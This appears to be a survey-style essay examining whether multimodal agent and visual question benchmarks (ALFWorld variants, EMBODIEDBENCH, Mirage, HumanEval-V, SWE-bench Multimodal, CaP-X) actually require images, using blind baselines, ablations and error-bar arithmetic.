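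### "Visual" scores that included a description

Some results that look like GTR's come from agents that could read the text description. The best-known example is RL4VLM, which trains a vision-language model by rewarding its actions. Wei and colleagues list scores with and without the text for both RL4VLM and a LLaVA-7B model that only copied demonstrations.

| Agent | Image and description | Image only |
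|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, copying demonstrations | 18% | 6% |
| RL4VLM | 22% | 4% |

This is good evidence that the agents needed the text, though the comparison is imperfect. The scores with text come from earlier work, while the image-only scores come from GTR. The image-only agents also received their past actions, which the original RL4VLM agent did not. That extra information should have helped them, which makes the fall from 22% to 4% more striking.

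This distinction is easy to lose when one paper copies a number from another. Aissi and colleagues list RL4VLM, at 21%, among the models that "exclusively rely on visual information", but that figure almost certainly comes from the version with the description. A reader could easily conclude that RL4VLM completes a fifth of the tasks from images alone. A fair comparison would make VIPER's lead larger.

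*Towards Efficient Online Tuning of VLM Agents via Counterfactual Soft Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports 26.5% for its method, CoSo, and 22.7% for RL4VLM. It defines the agent's input as an image plus text, and that text could include a description. Its scores for Gemini (13.5%) and GPT-4V (19.4%) are also close to the 14% and 20% in the GTR paper, where both models are marked as having the description. CoSo's agent probably had it too. If so, its 26.5% doesn't show that it used images better than GTR's agent did.

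When an image replaces the description, the agent may still receive helpful text in a list of possible actions. In one episode in GTR, the agent has to put a keychain in a safe. The image shows a lamp and a TV stand. The agent writes that it should go to the safe because "the safe is mentioned in the admissible actions". It learned from the list, not the image, that the room contains a safe.

VIPER has a similar side channel, since it can choose only from a list of the actions possible at that moment. In one successful episode, the captioning model describes eggs on a kitchen counter and mentions no garbage can, but the agent then chooses "take egg 1 from garbagecan 1". The agent could take the right egg even though the caption had its location wrong, because the command came from the list.

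Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, provide a way to estimate how much such a list helps an agent. They built VizALF, a version of ALFWorld with images instead of scene descriptions, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to choose actions from different inputs. The table gives success rates as percentages of the tasks that could be completed in the simulator.

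| Input besides the goal and past actions | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.4 | 22.4 |
| Captions of the images | 53.2 | 20.3 |
| Exact list of possible actions, without images | 51.2 | 27.8 |
| Images | 55.3 | 27.8 |

In new rooms, the agent with the list did exactly as well as the agent with images, even though it couldn't see anything.

The images raised the score about 20 points above the blind baseline in familiar rooms but only 5.4 points, or about seven tasks, in new ones. In new rooms, captions did slightly worse than no observation, and so did images from a weaker encoder. When Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and text, with ResNet-50, the agent completed 12.9% of the tasks in new rooms. An agent that relies on a bad observation can do worse than one that guesses from general knowledge about houses.

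### Facts that the image doesn't show

Even an agent with perfect vision would have less information than a text agent. Aissi and colleagues print ALFWorld's text descriptions next to the matching images and point out that the descriptions include objects that aren't visible in the images. The text for one desk lists ten objects, including "pencil 2", "pencil 3", "alarmclock 2" and "alarmclock 3".

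A text agent can copy the name "drawer 3", but nothing in an image shows that number, so an image agent may see the drawer it wants without knowing which command will open it. Liu and colleagues removed the numbers from VizALF for this reason, so "cabinet 1" became "cabinet". The agent no longer has to guess a label, but in a room with nine cabinets it can't specify which one it means.

VIPER did worst on Pick Two tasks, completing 53% of them, compared with 71% to 92% of each other type. Aissi and colleagues attribute this to the missing numbers. That is plausible, but Pick Two is also harder for some agents that read the numbers. In the text games, AutoGen, a system of cooperating language models, completed 41% of Pick Two tasks and 77% of tasks overall. Part of VIPER's difficulty may therefore come from having more steps to complete and more to remember.

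A team could test this by removing the numbers and the hidden objects from the text and running the same text agent again. If its score fell on the Pick Two tasks, the missing facts would have caused the drop, since the test uses no images.

### Tasks that no agent could complete

An agent can also see the scene correctly and choose the right command but still fail because the simulator doesn't carry it out. Liu and colleagues found that 64 of VizALF's 187 test tasks in familiar rooms were impossible to complete, as were 52 of 190 in new rooms. They traced the problem to errors in the ALFWorld code that turns commands such as "take apple" into movements.

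A perfect agent would therefore have scored 65.8% in familiar rooms and 72.6% in new ones. Liu and colleagues divided every score by the success rate of an oracle agent, so their table can be read as a percentage of possible tasks. Without this adjustment, a team would have blamed the agent for failing impossible tasks, and many readers would have attributed those failures to vision. Their image agent's 55.3% in familiar rooms corresponds to about 36% of all the tasks, and its 27.8% in new rooms to about 20%.

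This correction can't be applied directly to other studies. EMMA's 82% and VIPER's 75% are both above the 72.6% that a perfect agent could reach in VizALF's new rooms, so those teams must have had different tasks or a simulator that worked better. Each team therefore needs to run a scripted expert on its own installation. ALFWorld's hand-written expert doesn't win all the text games either, so they need the same check, although failures there can't come from code that moves a simulated body.

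### Seeing badly or reasoning badly

When a task is possible and the image shows what the agent needs, a failure can still come from either perception or reasoning. VIPER makes the two easier to tell apart because its captions record what it perceived. In one failed episode, the agent has to put a hot potato in the fridge, but the caption of a kitchen table mentions a tomato and leaves out the potato. The agent picks up the tomato, heats it and puts it in the fridge. The mistake began with the caption, but Aissi and colleagues also count a reasoning error, because an agent that has seen no potato should keep looking for one.

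Aissi and colleagues' example of a pure reasoning error is less convincing. The task is to put a box on the dresser. The caption mentions a box on the sofa, and the agent chooses "go to sofa 1". The researchers classify this as a mistake, but going to the sofa could be a sensible way to reach the box. The agent later takes a box and twice heads for the dresser without finishing the task. It does seem to have failed at something other than recognition, but perhaps not at the step they chose. Even with a written record of what the agent perceived, someone has to judge what a good decision would have been.

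The team also swapped VIPER's parts. Replacing its captioning model with one about 36 times larger changed the success rate by about 2 points, while replacing the 7-billion-parameter language model with a 1-billion-parameter one lowered it from 72% to 57%. They conclude that reasoning matters more than perception. The experiment shows that a better language model helps, but the small difference between the captioning models doesn't show that perception is good enough. Both captioning models may miss the same objects, and neither is given the goal when it generates a caption. Running VIPER with perfect descriptions would show how many points it loses because of its captions, but the team doesn't report that test.

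GPT-4o's scores in the GTR-Turbo paper also suggest that trouble interpreting images isn't the only reason for low scores. GPT-4o completed 67% of the cleaning tasks and none of the cooling tasks, though both require the agent to find an object, carry it to a fixed place in the kitchen, and then put it somewhere else. Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 14% of the cleaning tasks and 27% of the cooling tasks, so it must have been possible to interpret the images in the cooling tasks. Wei and colleagues don't explain the pattern. GPT-4o may have misunderstood how the game's "cool" command works, which would have lowered its score in the text games too.

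A card game from the same line of research gives a clearer separation. In EZPoints, the agent sees two playing cards and must build a formula that equals 12. In Points24, it sees four cards and must reach 24. GPT-4o won 79% of the EZPoints games and 2.5% of the Points24 games. If winning at EZPoints requires reading both cards correctly, GPT-4o reads a pair correctly at least 79% of the time. If its errors are independent, it should read two pairs correctly at least

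0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 62%

of the time. Misread cards therefore can't account for most of its losses at Points24. Some deals have no solution, but much of the difficulty must lie in finding a formula and building it one symbol at a time. The GTR team confirmed part of this by giving GPT-4o a program that finds valid formulas from the cards it has read. Its success rate rose to 13.5%, although its vision hadn't changed.

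Training can make these causes interact. Agents rewarded only for their actions sometimes develop what the GTR team calls thought collapse, writing nearly the same reasoning whatever the image shows. In the keychain episode, the agent chose "look" in eight of the ten printed steps and repeatedly wrote that the image gave it no useful information. A larger model and twice as much training didn't prevent the problem in the card game. An agent that misreads images at first also completes fewer tasks, so it has fewer rewards to learn from. Wei and colleagues warn that their self-taught version can fail if the starting success rate is below about 5%. A modest weakness in perception at the start of training could therefore lead to a much lower final score.

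Household tasks are poorly suited to studying the last of these causes, because an image and a description of a kitchen never contain exactly the same information. Researchers can match the information more closely by presenting the same content as text and as an image. In TokenSwap, a test of this kind, scores fell by 13.5 to about 20 points when pictures replaced words. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), an error analysis of more than 5,000 cases, examines whether such drops occur because the model misreads the picture or because it reasons worse about what it read.

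### How to split the drop into its causes

A fall in score from text to images does not by itself measure perception. GPT-4o completed 48% of the text games in the GiGPO study and 42% of the image tasks in the GTR-Turbo study, a difference of 6 points. Trained agents with 7 billion parameters scored 90.8% and 15% in the same two studies, a difference of 76 points. The second difference is so large because the text agent had learned to play its games extremely well, while the image agent had not learned to play from images. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4o has almost perfect vision and the smaller model almost none. Even the 6-point difference is unreliable, because the studies also used different prompts.

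A controlled comparison would run one model under five conditions with the same goals, and would provide either the same list of actions in every condition or no list in any.

| Condition | What the model receives at each step | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| T | The ordinary text game's description | 90% |
| V | A correct description of only what the camera shows | 70% |
| D | The model's own description of the image | 55% |
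| I | The image | 45% |
| B | A blank image | 30% |

All the conditions except T would run in the simulator. The total drop then splits into three parts:

T − I = (T − V) + (V − D) + (D − I)

With the invented numbers, the model loses 45 points. It loses 20 when the text no longer includes hidden facts and the simulator has to carry out the commands. A scripted expert can show how many of those 20 come from impossible tasks. The model loses another 15 when it has to describe the scene itself, which measures its perception errors. It loses the last 10 when it acts directly from the image, although its own description of the same image was good enough to score 55%. This suggests that the model can extract information from the image but makes less use of it when acting directly. As a check, the blank-image test shows that the pictures added only 15 points to this model's score.

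The split is only approximate. A model may detect an object but leave it out of its description, which would make its perception look worse than it is. Asking about the objects in the goal would reduce that problem. Training is a bigger complication, since an agent trained on text may do badly with images just because they are new to it. To control for this, a team can either use a model with no training on the tasks or give the model the same amount of training in every condition.

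Earlier studies have run parts of this comparison. BUTLER's run with perfect object detection was close to condition V. Liu and colleagues ran their agent with images and with no observations, and measured how many tasks were possible. Aissi and colleagues compared agents that act on captions with agents that act directly on images. The two kinds of agent scored similarly after the same training on demonstrations, though they used different models. None of these teams ran all five conditions with a single model.

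## Do benchmarks with images need the images?

An agent doesn't always need the images a benchmark supplies. In EMBODIEDBENCH, GPT-4o completed 56.3% of one set of household tasks with camera images and 58.0% without them. Many tests that ask questions about pictures have the same problem. A high blind baseline, meaning a high score without images, shows that a model can do the tasks without vision, so its score with images isn't good evidence of visual grounding. It doesn't show that the model ignores images when it has them, which takes a different experiment to test.

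### Early blind baselines

Researchers were testing models without images before language-model agents existed. *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering* (2015) trained "blind" models that received only the question, and a "deaf" one that received the image and the type of question. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), the best model with images answered 19.4% of questions correctly, and the best one without images answered 17.2%. People guessing without the images answered 7.9% correctly.

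In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house, receives a question such as "What color is the car?", and has to walk to the car before answering. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested programs that never entered the house. One of them looked up the same question in the training data, gave its most common answer there, and was right 48.5% of the time. The best trained agent scored 53.6% when it started 10 steps from the object and 44.3% when it started 50 steps away. Looking up the question worked because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in training, and some answers were much more common than others.

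*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) replied that the blindfolded program navigates no better than chance, while the other agents learn to approach the object. This is a fair defence of the agents' navigation, but it doesn't show that they used what they saw to answer the questions.

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) ran a similar test on agents that follow written directions through scans of real homes. They replaced the images, the directions or both with zeros. In unfamiliar homes, the agent without images reached its destination 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. But both agents had trained only along correct routes. When agents chose their own steps in training, and so saw more of each home, the full agent scored 21.8% and the one without images 13.9%. A blind baseline's score therefore depends on the agent's training as well as on the tasks.

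Thomason and colleagues also found a set of questions that blind models could not exploit. Its designers had randomised the rooms so that no answer was much more common than the others. A model given only the question scored 41.7%, the same as always giving the most common answer, while a model also given a map of the objects scored 88.3%.

By 2024, language models without images ("blind" models) could guess answers from general knowledge, without any training on the task. *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,636 questions that people had written about indoor scenes. GPT-4 scored 33.5 out of 100 without images, GPT-4V scored 49.6 with 50 frames of video, and people scored 86.8. GPT-4V therefore closed about 30% of the gap between blind guessing and human performance. Its score may include some blind guesses, because *OpenEQA* used a blind model's answer whenever a model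 with visual input declined to answer. According to the project page, visual input helped most with recognising and locating objects, while scores on several other kinds of question stayed close to the blind baseline.

### EMBODIEDBENCH with the images removed

In EMBODIEDBENCH, Yang and colleagues ran two OpenAI models with and without images in the benchmark's four environments. The agents use high-level actions in EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, and low-level actions in the other two. The table gives success rates as percentages.

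| Environment | Tasks | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | 57.7 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | 28.9 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that removing vision lowers performance by 40% to 70% on low-level tasks and makes little difference on high-level ones. The range holds for GPT-4o, which lost 70% of its successes in navigation and 44% in manipulation. GPT-4o-mini lost three quarters of its navigation successes but did slightly better at manipulation without images, completing about 15 tasks instead of 11. Its manipulation score with images was already so low that removing them could not reduce it much.

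The interface explains much of this pattern. In EB-ALFRED, the "find" command works for any object, as *RoboAgent* notes, whereas an ALFWorld agent has to search. The prompt also lists 171 to 298 valid skills. The number depends on how many objects are in the room, so the list gives the agent a good idea of what is there. After each command, a written message reports whether it was valid and, if not, possible reasons. An agent without a camera can therefore find an apple, pick it up, find the fridge, open it and put the apple inside, using the messages to correct any mistakes.

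Yang and colleagues measured how much some of this text helps on the 50 basic EB-ALFRED tasks. Without the messages, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 10 percentage points (five tasks) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 8 (four tasks). The prompt normally contains ten worked examples, and without any of them the success rate fell to about 40%.

GPT-4o did almost as well without images on EB-Habitat, where agents can navigate only to receptacles, so the "find" command can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o may have gone to likely places and tried to pick up the object at each one, much as Patrol searches in ALFWorld, but Yang and colleagues don't report how it found objects without images.

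Even tasks written to test vision didn't clearly need images. One subset of EB-ALFRED refers to objects by their colour or shape instead of their names. GPT-4o completed 23 of these 50 tasks with images and 26 without. It probably matched some descriptions to the names in the skill list, as a reader could match "red fruit" to "apple" without seeing the apple.

Perception errors made up 4% of GPT-4o's sampled failures in EB-ALFRED and 33% in EB-Manipulation. The 4% is weak evidence that the model saw the rooms correctly, because the simulator handled most of the search for objects.

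### What 300 tasks can show

GPT-4o's 1.7-point advantage without images in EB-ALFRED is too small to mean that images made it worse. If we treat the two runs as independent samples of 300 tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.563 × 0.437 / 300 + 0.580 × 0.420 / 300) ≈ 0.040

or about 4 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the effect of adding images runs from −9.6 to +6.2 points. The result is therefore compatible with images doing nothing, with a modest benefit, and with a modest harm. The 3-point advantage for images in EB-Habitat is also within the error. In EB-Navigation, the 40-point difference is about eleven times its standard error, so there is no doubt that the images helped.

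Because the two runs used the same tasks, comparing them task by task could be more precise. For example, if the outcome differed on one task in five, the standard error would be about 2.6 points. But Yang and colleagues report only the totals. GPT-4o completed 169 tasks with images and 174 without, and the number it completed in both runs could be anywhere from 43 to 169. If that number were near 43, the images would have changed the outcome of most tasks, even though the scores were almost equal. That is unlikely, but the totals alone can't rule it out.

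The averages may also hide tasks where vision mattered. On the long tasks in EB-Habitat, GPT-4o completed 32 of 50 with images and 18 without, the largest difference among the twelve high-level subsets. On the long tasks in EB-ALFRED, it completed 27 in both conditions. A large difference is more likely to appear by chance when there are twelve subsets to compare, so the EB-Habitat result is worth repeating with more tasks.

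### Results with newer models

Newer models also plan well in household tasks without locating objects accurately. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) gave several models separate tests of object detection and planning, based on ALFRED. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.8 on detection, GPT-5 scored 24.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.5. Their planning scores were almost identical, at 0.819, 0.801 and 0.812 respectively. Claude's detection score is so low that it may have had trouble with the answer format. Even so, we can infer very little from a model's planning score on these tasks about how well it locates objects.

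An agent can also score higher on EB-ALFRED without better vision. *BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o a written memory of its recent actions, earlier tasks and the places where it had encountered objects. Its success rate rose from 56.3% to 75.0%, though the same model was interpreting the images.

*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) used planning questions about videos and found a much larger effect of vision. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.0 overall with the videos and 20.1 without them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 38.2 and 19.4. On the four-option questions, models without vision averaged 22% to 26%, about the same as random guessing.

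"Without vision" means something different in each benchmark. The video study removed both the videos and the written information derived from them. EMBODIEDBENCH removed the images but left the agent with a list of skills and messages from the simulator, so its result shows how little the images added to that text. If Yang and colleagues had also removed the text, the agent would probably have done much worse, as the agents in ALFWorld did when Chen and Chen removed both the observations and an accurate command list.

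### Questions about images that models never saw

Questions about still pictures are simpler to test because no simulator supplies hints. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. Every model, on average, described visual details without expressing doubt in more than 60% of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Most models described unseen details even more often when told to base their statements on the visual evidence.

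The team then removed the images from six standard benchmarks, three of them medical. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. Asadi and colleagues call this ratio the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The ratio doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 71%. A high ratio is more worrying when there are many possible answers.

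Another of their experiments is harder to attribute to luck. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with every X-ray removed. On a held-out test, it outscored all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. The radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, so their lower scores don't mean they knew less about chests. Patrol does something similar in ALFWorld with its table of where objects usually are.

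The wording of the prompt also affects the blind baseline. When the team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They suggest that a model responding as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. The extra instruction might also have made the model more cautious. Either way, testing only with the warning may underestimate how much of a benchmark a model can answer without images.

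Answer options can also help a model. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which evaluates vision-language models in Polish, includes one test without the image and another that removes the question but keeps the image and any answer options. A high score on the second test would suggest that the right option stands out even without the question.

### Filtering out the blind answers

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. They run each model without images, remove every question that at least one model answers correctly, then give the models the images and compare them on the remaining questions. With three models, this removed 77.0% of the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, 74.3% of the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

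The large share of removed questions sounds like proof that most of them don't need images, but some of it is luck. Suppose that every question has five options and truly requires its image. Three models guessing independently would still get at least one correct answer on

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions. B-Clean would remove almost half of a perfect benchmark. Running each model several times and removing only the questions that it answers correctly more often than chance would predict would waste fewer good ones.

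The filter also changes the mix of questions, because it keeps those the models guessed wrong, including any with an incorrect answer key. On the filtered MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. Asadi and colleagues seem right to warn against treating these scores as absolute measures.

Researchers can also write questions that need the image from the start. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Without the images, six open models answered only about 1–9% of questions correctly. Their scores were this low even on the original questions, 40–69% of which they answered correctly with the images. The scores without images may be low partly because the models had to write their own answers, which makes a lucky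 guess less likely than when picking from a list of options.

One version of the questions was written from the image alone, not adapted from an earlier question. It was the hardest version for every model, but human reviewers corrected 42.8% of its generated answers, compared with 12–22% for the other versions. Some of those errors may have come from the question writer misreading the image.

### What kind of visual information a question needs

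A question may require information from an image without requiring a model that can process images. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* tests this with the Vision-Stripping Test. The same text-only model, Qwen3-8B, answers every question, and only the written information it receives about the image changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMMU (an earlier version of MMMU-Pro) and ChartQA (questions about charts).

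| Information about the image | MMMU | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| Any text in the image | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Text, with layout, tables and formulas | 50.2 | 15.0 |
| A general caption | 55.4 | 21.0 |
| A caption written for the question | 51.1 | 29.0 |
| Several rounds of tools and captions | 63.0 | 33.0 |

The text-only model answered almost half of the MMMU questions with no information about the image, but almost none of the ChartQA questions. On ChartQA, it mattered whether the caption writer knew the question. A general caption might mention that sales rose but omit the value for 2014. The ChartQA scores have wide margins of error. With the caption written for the question, the range is about 21% to 39%, so small differences in the ChartQA column mean little.

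The test also credits each kind of information with the questions that the model first answers correctly after receiving that information. This is meant to isolate what the image contributed. On multiple-choice questions, however, each new attempt is another chance to guess correctly, so some of the credited answers are lucky guesses.

The test describes the questions, and it can't show whether a vision-language model uses its images, because the model that answers never receives one.

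### Did the model ignore the image?

Suppose most bathtubs in a benchmark are grey. A model without the image guesses "grey" when asked what colour one is. A model with the image may give the same answer because it sees a grey bathtub. If both score 80%, the benchmark can't distinguish them, even though the second model may be using the image. Editing the image, for example to make the bathtub green, would show whether it is.

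In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it neglects an image. They labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. Simple classifiers could predict this label from the activations of two open models while the image was present. For radiology questions, the standard linear classifier was right 72–75% of the time on one type of activation, and a method that compared matched examples reached 96–97%. But giving the same answer without the image doesn't show that the model ignored the image when it had it. A model that recognises pneumonia in a scan, and would have guessed pneumonia anyway, can get the same label as one that never used the scan. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that they use a proxy, and leave causal tests to future work.

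The filtered questions in *Mirage* provide better evidence that models use images. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 67.1% of the questions left in MMMU-Pro after filtering when it had the images, having failed all of them without. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, but that is unlikely to account for two thirds. The images must have helped with many of these questions, even though GPT-5.1 could answer 48% of the original benchmark without them. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

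A low score without images shows that a model needs the image, but not that it looks at it carefully. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without images, the models scored 50–57%, close to chance. With 75% of the image blacked out, they still scored 76–81%, compared with 94–98% normally, so they often didn't need much of the image.

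Lan and colleagues then edited the object itself, only in pictures where the correct answer was "yes". When they blacked out the object's exact shape, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time, down from 96%. This may be reasonable, since the black outline of a baseball glove still looks like a baseball glove. Covering a rectangle around the object lowered the figure to 74%. The rest of the scene could still suggest the answer, because a baseball player on a field usually has a glove.

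Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a stronger test, because the correct answer becomes "no". Qwen3-VL-32B still said "yes" 35% of the time, and the other models ranged from 27% to 63%. If the edited pictures are typical of the originals, Qwen3-VL-32B said "yes" about 96% of the time before the edit, so it used the object in many cases and missed the change in many others. Some errors could come from the editing, for instance if a second glove remained in the background.

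A model can also become less certain without changing its answer. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If the probability of "yes" falls from 99% to 60%, the answer is still "yes", but Δ falls from about 4.6 to 0.4. In the experiments, covering or replacing the object lowered Δ, including in cases where accuracy did not show the effect. Δ stayed well above its level with no image, so the models were still getting support for "yes" from the rest of the picture.

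Making an image harder to see is a less informative test of whether a model uses it than changing what it shows. *DarkQA* (2025) darkened images from OpenEQA, and GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% to 66.8%, while people's fell from 85.1% to 50.7%. GPT-4o's smaller drop may mean that it relied more on guesses than people did, or that it detected differences in brightness too faint for people to see. Unlike further darkening, replacing an object in the image would separate these explanations.

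| Change to the input | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Remove the image | Whether the model can answer without it |
| Darken or blur the image | How well the model copes with a poor image, or how well it guesses |
| Cover the relevant object | Whether the answer depends on that object or on its surroundings |
| Replace the object so that the correct answer changes | Whether the model follows the image when its usual guess is wrong |
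| Change something irrelevant, or repeat the same input | How often the answer changes for no good reason |

In EB-ALFRED, some of these edits would not test whether the agent had looked at the image. If someone moved the apple from the counter to the table, the correct command would still be "find an apple", so an agent that didn't notice the move would make no mistake. In EB-Navigation, moving the apple from the left of the image to the right can change which way the agent should turn, so it would test whether the agent had looked.

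## How do benchmarks combine language, vision and code?

Images added little in EMBODIEDBENCH's household tasks because the agents could get most of what they needed from text. A coding agent can write and run programs during its task, which gives it even more ways to get text but also lets it extract more information from an image.

Code in these benchmarks can be the product, when an image shows what a program should do; the controller, when a program moves a robot or a game character; or a tool, when a program crops, measures or searches an image. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that work with images and code, warns that scores are hard to compare unless reports specify what they test and how they control leakage.

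### Programs specified by an image

*HumanEval-V* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 253 small programming tasks that each depend on a diagram. A diagram might show a grid of numbers, with arrows indicating where each number moves. The model also receives brief instructions and the first line of a Python function, and has to write the rest of the function. The function must pass every test case, so a model can rarely succeed by guessing.

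Five leading models of the time solved none of the tasks without the diagrams. With the diagrams, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.8% on its first attempt, and OpenAI's o1 solved 40.6%.

GPT-4o solved 96.5% of the tasks within three attempts when people's written descriptions replaced the diagrams, compared with 40.5% when it worked from its own descriptions. It could therefore write the programs, and most of its failures came from interpreting the diagrams. Interpreting a diagram meant recognising arrows and shapes and also working out the rule behind the pattern, and the human descriptions stated that rule.

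Claude's score rose to 55.3% when it could revise a failed program up to four times. After each failure, it received error messages or the inputs and expected outputs of the failed tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 90% of the corrections across models to a better understanding of the diagram and task, and found no program that just copied the expected answers. But a model that has misread the diagram can still infer a rule from examples of inputs and outputs. Giving the model the same feedback without the diagram would show how often that happens.

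*SWE-bench Multimodal*, by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), uses larger programs. Its 619 tasks come from real problem reports for 17 JavaScript libraries, which draw things like maps, charts and web pages. Each task has at least one image, in the report or the tests, and the agent has to change the library's code until the tests pass. The best agent in 2024 solved 12.2% of the test tasks.

Human annotators judged the images necessary for 83.5% of the tasks whose reports included them, but removing the images lowered scores by only 2 to 3 percentage points on a development set of 102 tasks. The score of one agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 16% to 13% overall, and from 17.6% to 8.8% on the tasks whose images the annotators had judged necessary. Images evidently helped with some of these tasks, while the written report and the code were enough for others. When an image contained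 little beyond text, such as an error message, the agent did equally well without it.

Newer models score much higher. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multimodal* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 59.4% in July 2026. Anthropic ran that test with its own software, so some of the increase may come from the software rather than the model. A blind baseline, run without the images, would show how much of the 59.4% depends on vision.

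### Programs that control a robot

In a 2023 approach called Code as Policies, language models wrote programs to control robots. Fu, Yu and colleagues point out in *CaP-X* (2026) that those programs relied on powerful ready-made commands, such as one that stacks objects in a given order. So it was unclear how much of the success came from the model and how much from the people who wrote the commands.

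Their own benchmark varies this help. Twelve models write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another. Each task has 100 trials per condition.

| Condition | Commands | Information about the scene |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | The simulator's exact record |
| S2 | High-level | Vision tools that process camera images |
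| S3 | Low-level, with examples of use | As S2 |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | As S2 |
| M1 | High-level, over several turns | As S2, plus the program's printed output and errors |
| M2 | As M1 | As M1, plus the camera image |
| M3 | As M1 | As M1, plus another model's written account of the image |
| M4 | Low-level with examples, over several turns | As M3 |

The models did better with more powerful commands. In S4, seven of the paper's authors wrote programs using the same commands as the models. Their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched that rate. The comparison favours the people because they could debug their programs, while the models had one attempt.

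Models succeeded less often in M2, which added the camera image, than in M1. They did best in M3, where a vision-language model described the image and what had changed since the previous turn. Fu and colleagues suggest that models have had little training in combining code with images of a robot at work.

But M3 also provides some planning. In one demonstration, the robot had to put a blue cube on a yellow one, but the blue cube was at the bottom of a tower of three. The written account listed the cubes and included advice to remove the green one on top, then the yellow one. The account can also indicate to the coding agent whether the task is complete. Part of M3's advantage may therefore come from a second model's reasoning about the task, rather than from receiving the scene as text.

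### Programs that examine an image

A robot program can also contain its own visual checks. To find a spill, one program from the CaP-X experiments prompted Molmo, a vision-language model, to point at the "brown spill". It then passed that point to SAM3, a model that marks an object's pixels. If Molmo found nothing, the program prompted SAM3 with "stain", then with "brown liquid".

Another program checked whether the robot had lifted a red cube. SAM3 marked the cube's pixels, and a depth camera gave the distance z to each one. For a pixel in column u and row v, the program calculated a position relative to the camera:

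X = (u − cₓ) z / fₓ  and  Y = (v − c_y) z / f_y

Here cₓ and c_y mark the centre of the image, and fₓ and f_y describe the lens. With fₓ = 400, for example, a point 80 columns right of centre and 1 metre away is 0.2 metres to the right. The program converted these positions to the robot's coordinates and averaged the heights. If the average was above 0.15, it treated the cube as lifted. Otherwise, it opened the gripper, took a new image and tried again. GiGPO-7B, the text agent trained on ALFWorld, almost never made this kind of check after a failed command.

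*Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026) tested whether a separate step for examining images still helps a model that already has strong vision. The task was to reproduce 100 images as SVG, a format that stores a drawing as code. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on every measure when it could call visual tools. The tools used the same model, so a second model with better vision can't explain the gain. Directing the model's attention to specific visual questions may have helped, though reproducing an image is very different from controlling a robot.

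Some newer benchmarks require an agent to keep returning to the visual evidence. *AgentVista* (2026), for example, uses realistic images and long tasks that require switching between several types of tool. An agent that reads the image once and then works from its own notes should do badly on such tasks.

### VisualAgentBench and its successors

*VisualAgentBench*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is the multimodal successor to AgentBench, which used ALFWorld's text games as its household test. It has 746 test tasks in five environments. GPT-4o had the highest average score, at 36.2%.

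| Environment | Example | Test tasks | GPT-4o's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household simulator | Put eight plates in a kitchen cabinet | 181 | 41.4% |
| Minecraft | Obtain a fishing rod | 116 | 55.2% |
| Android phone | Find and book a nearby restaurant | 119 | 31.9% |
| Websites | Summarise a product's reviews | 165 | 18.2% |
| Web-page styling | Repair a page to match a picture of the intended design | 165 | 34.5% |

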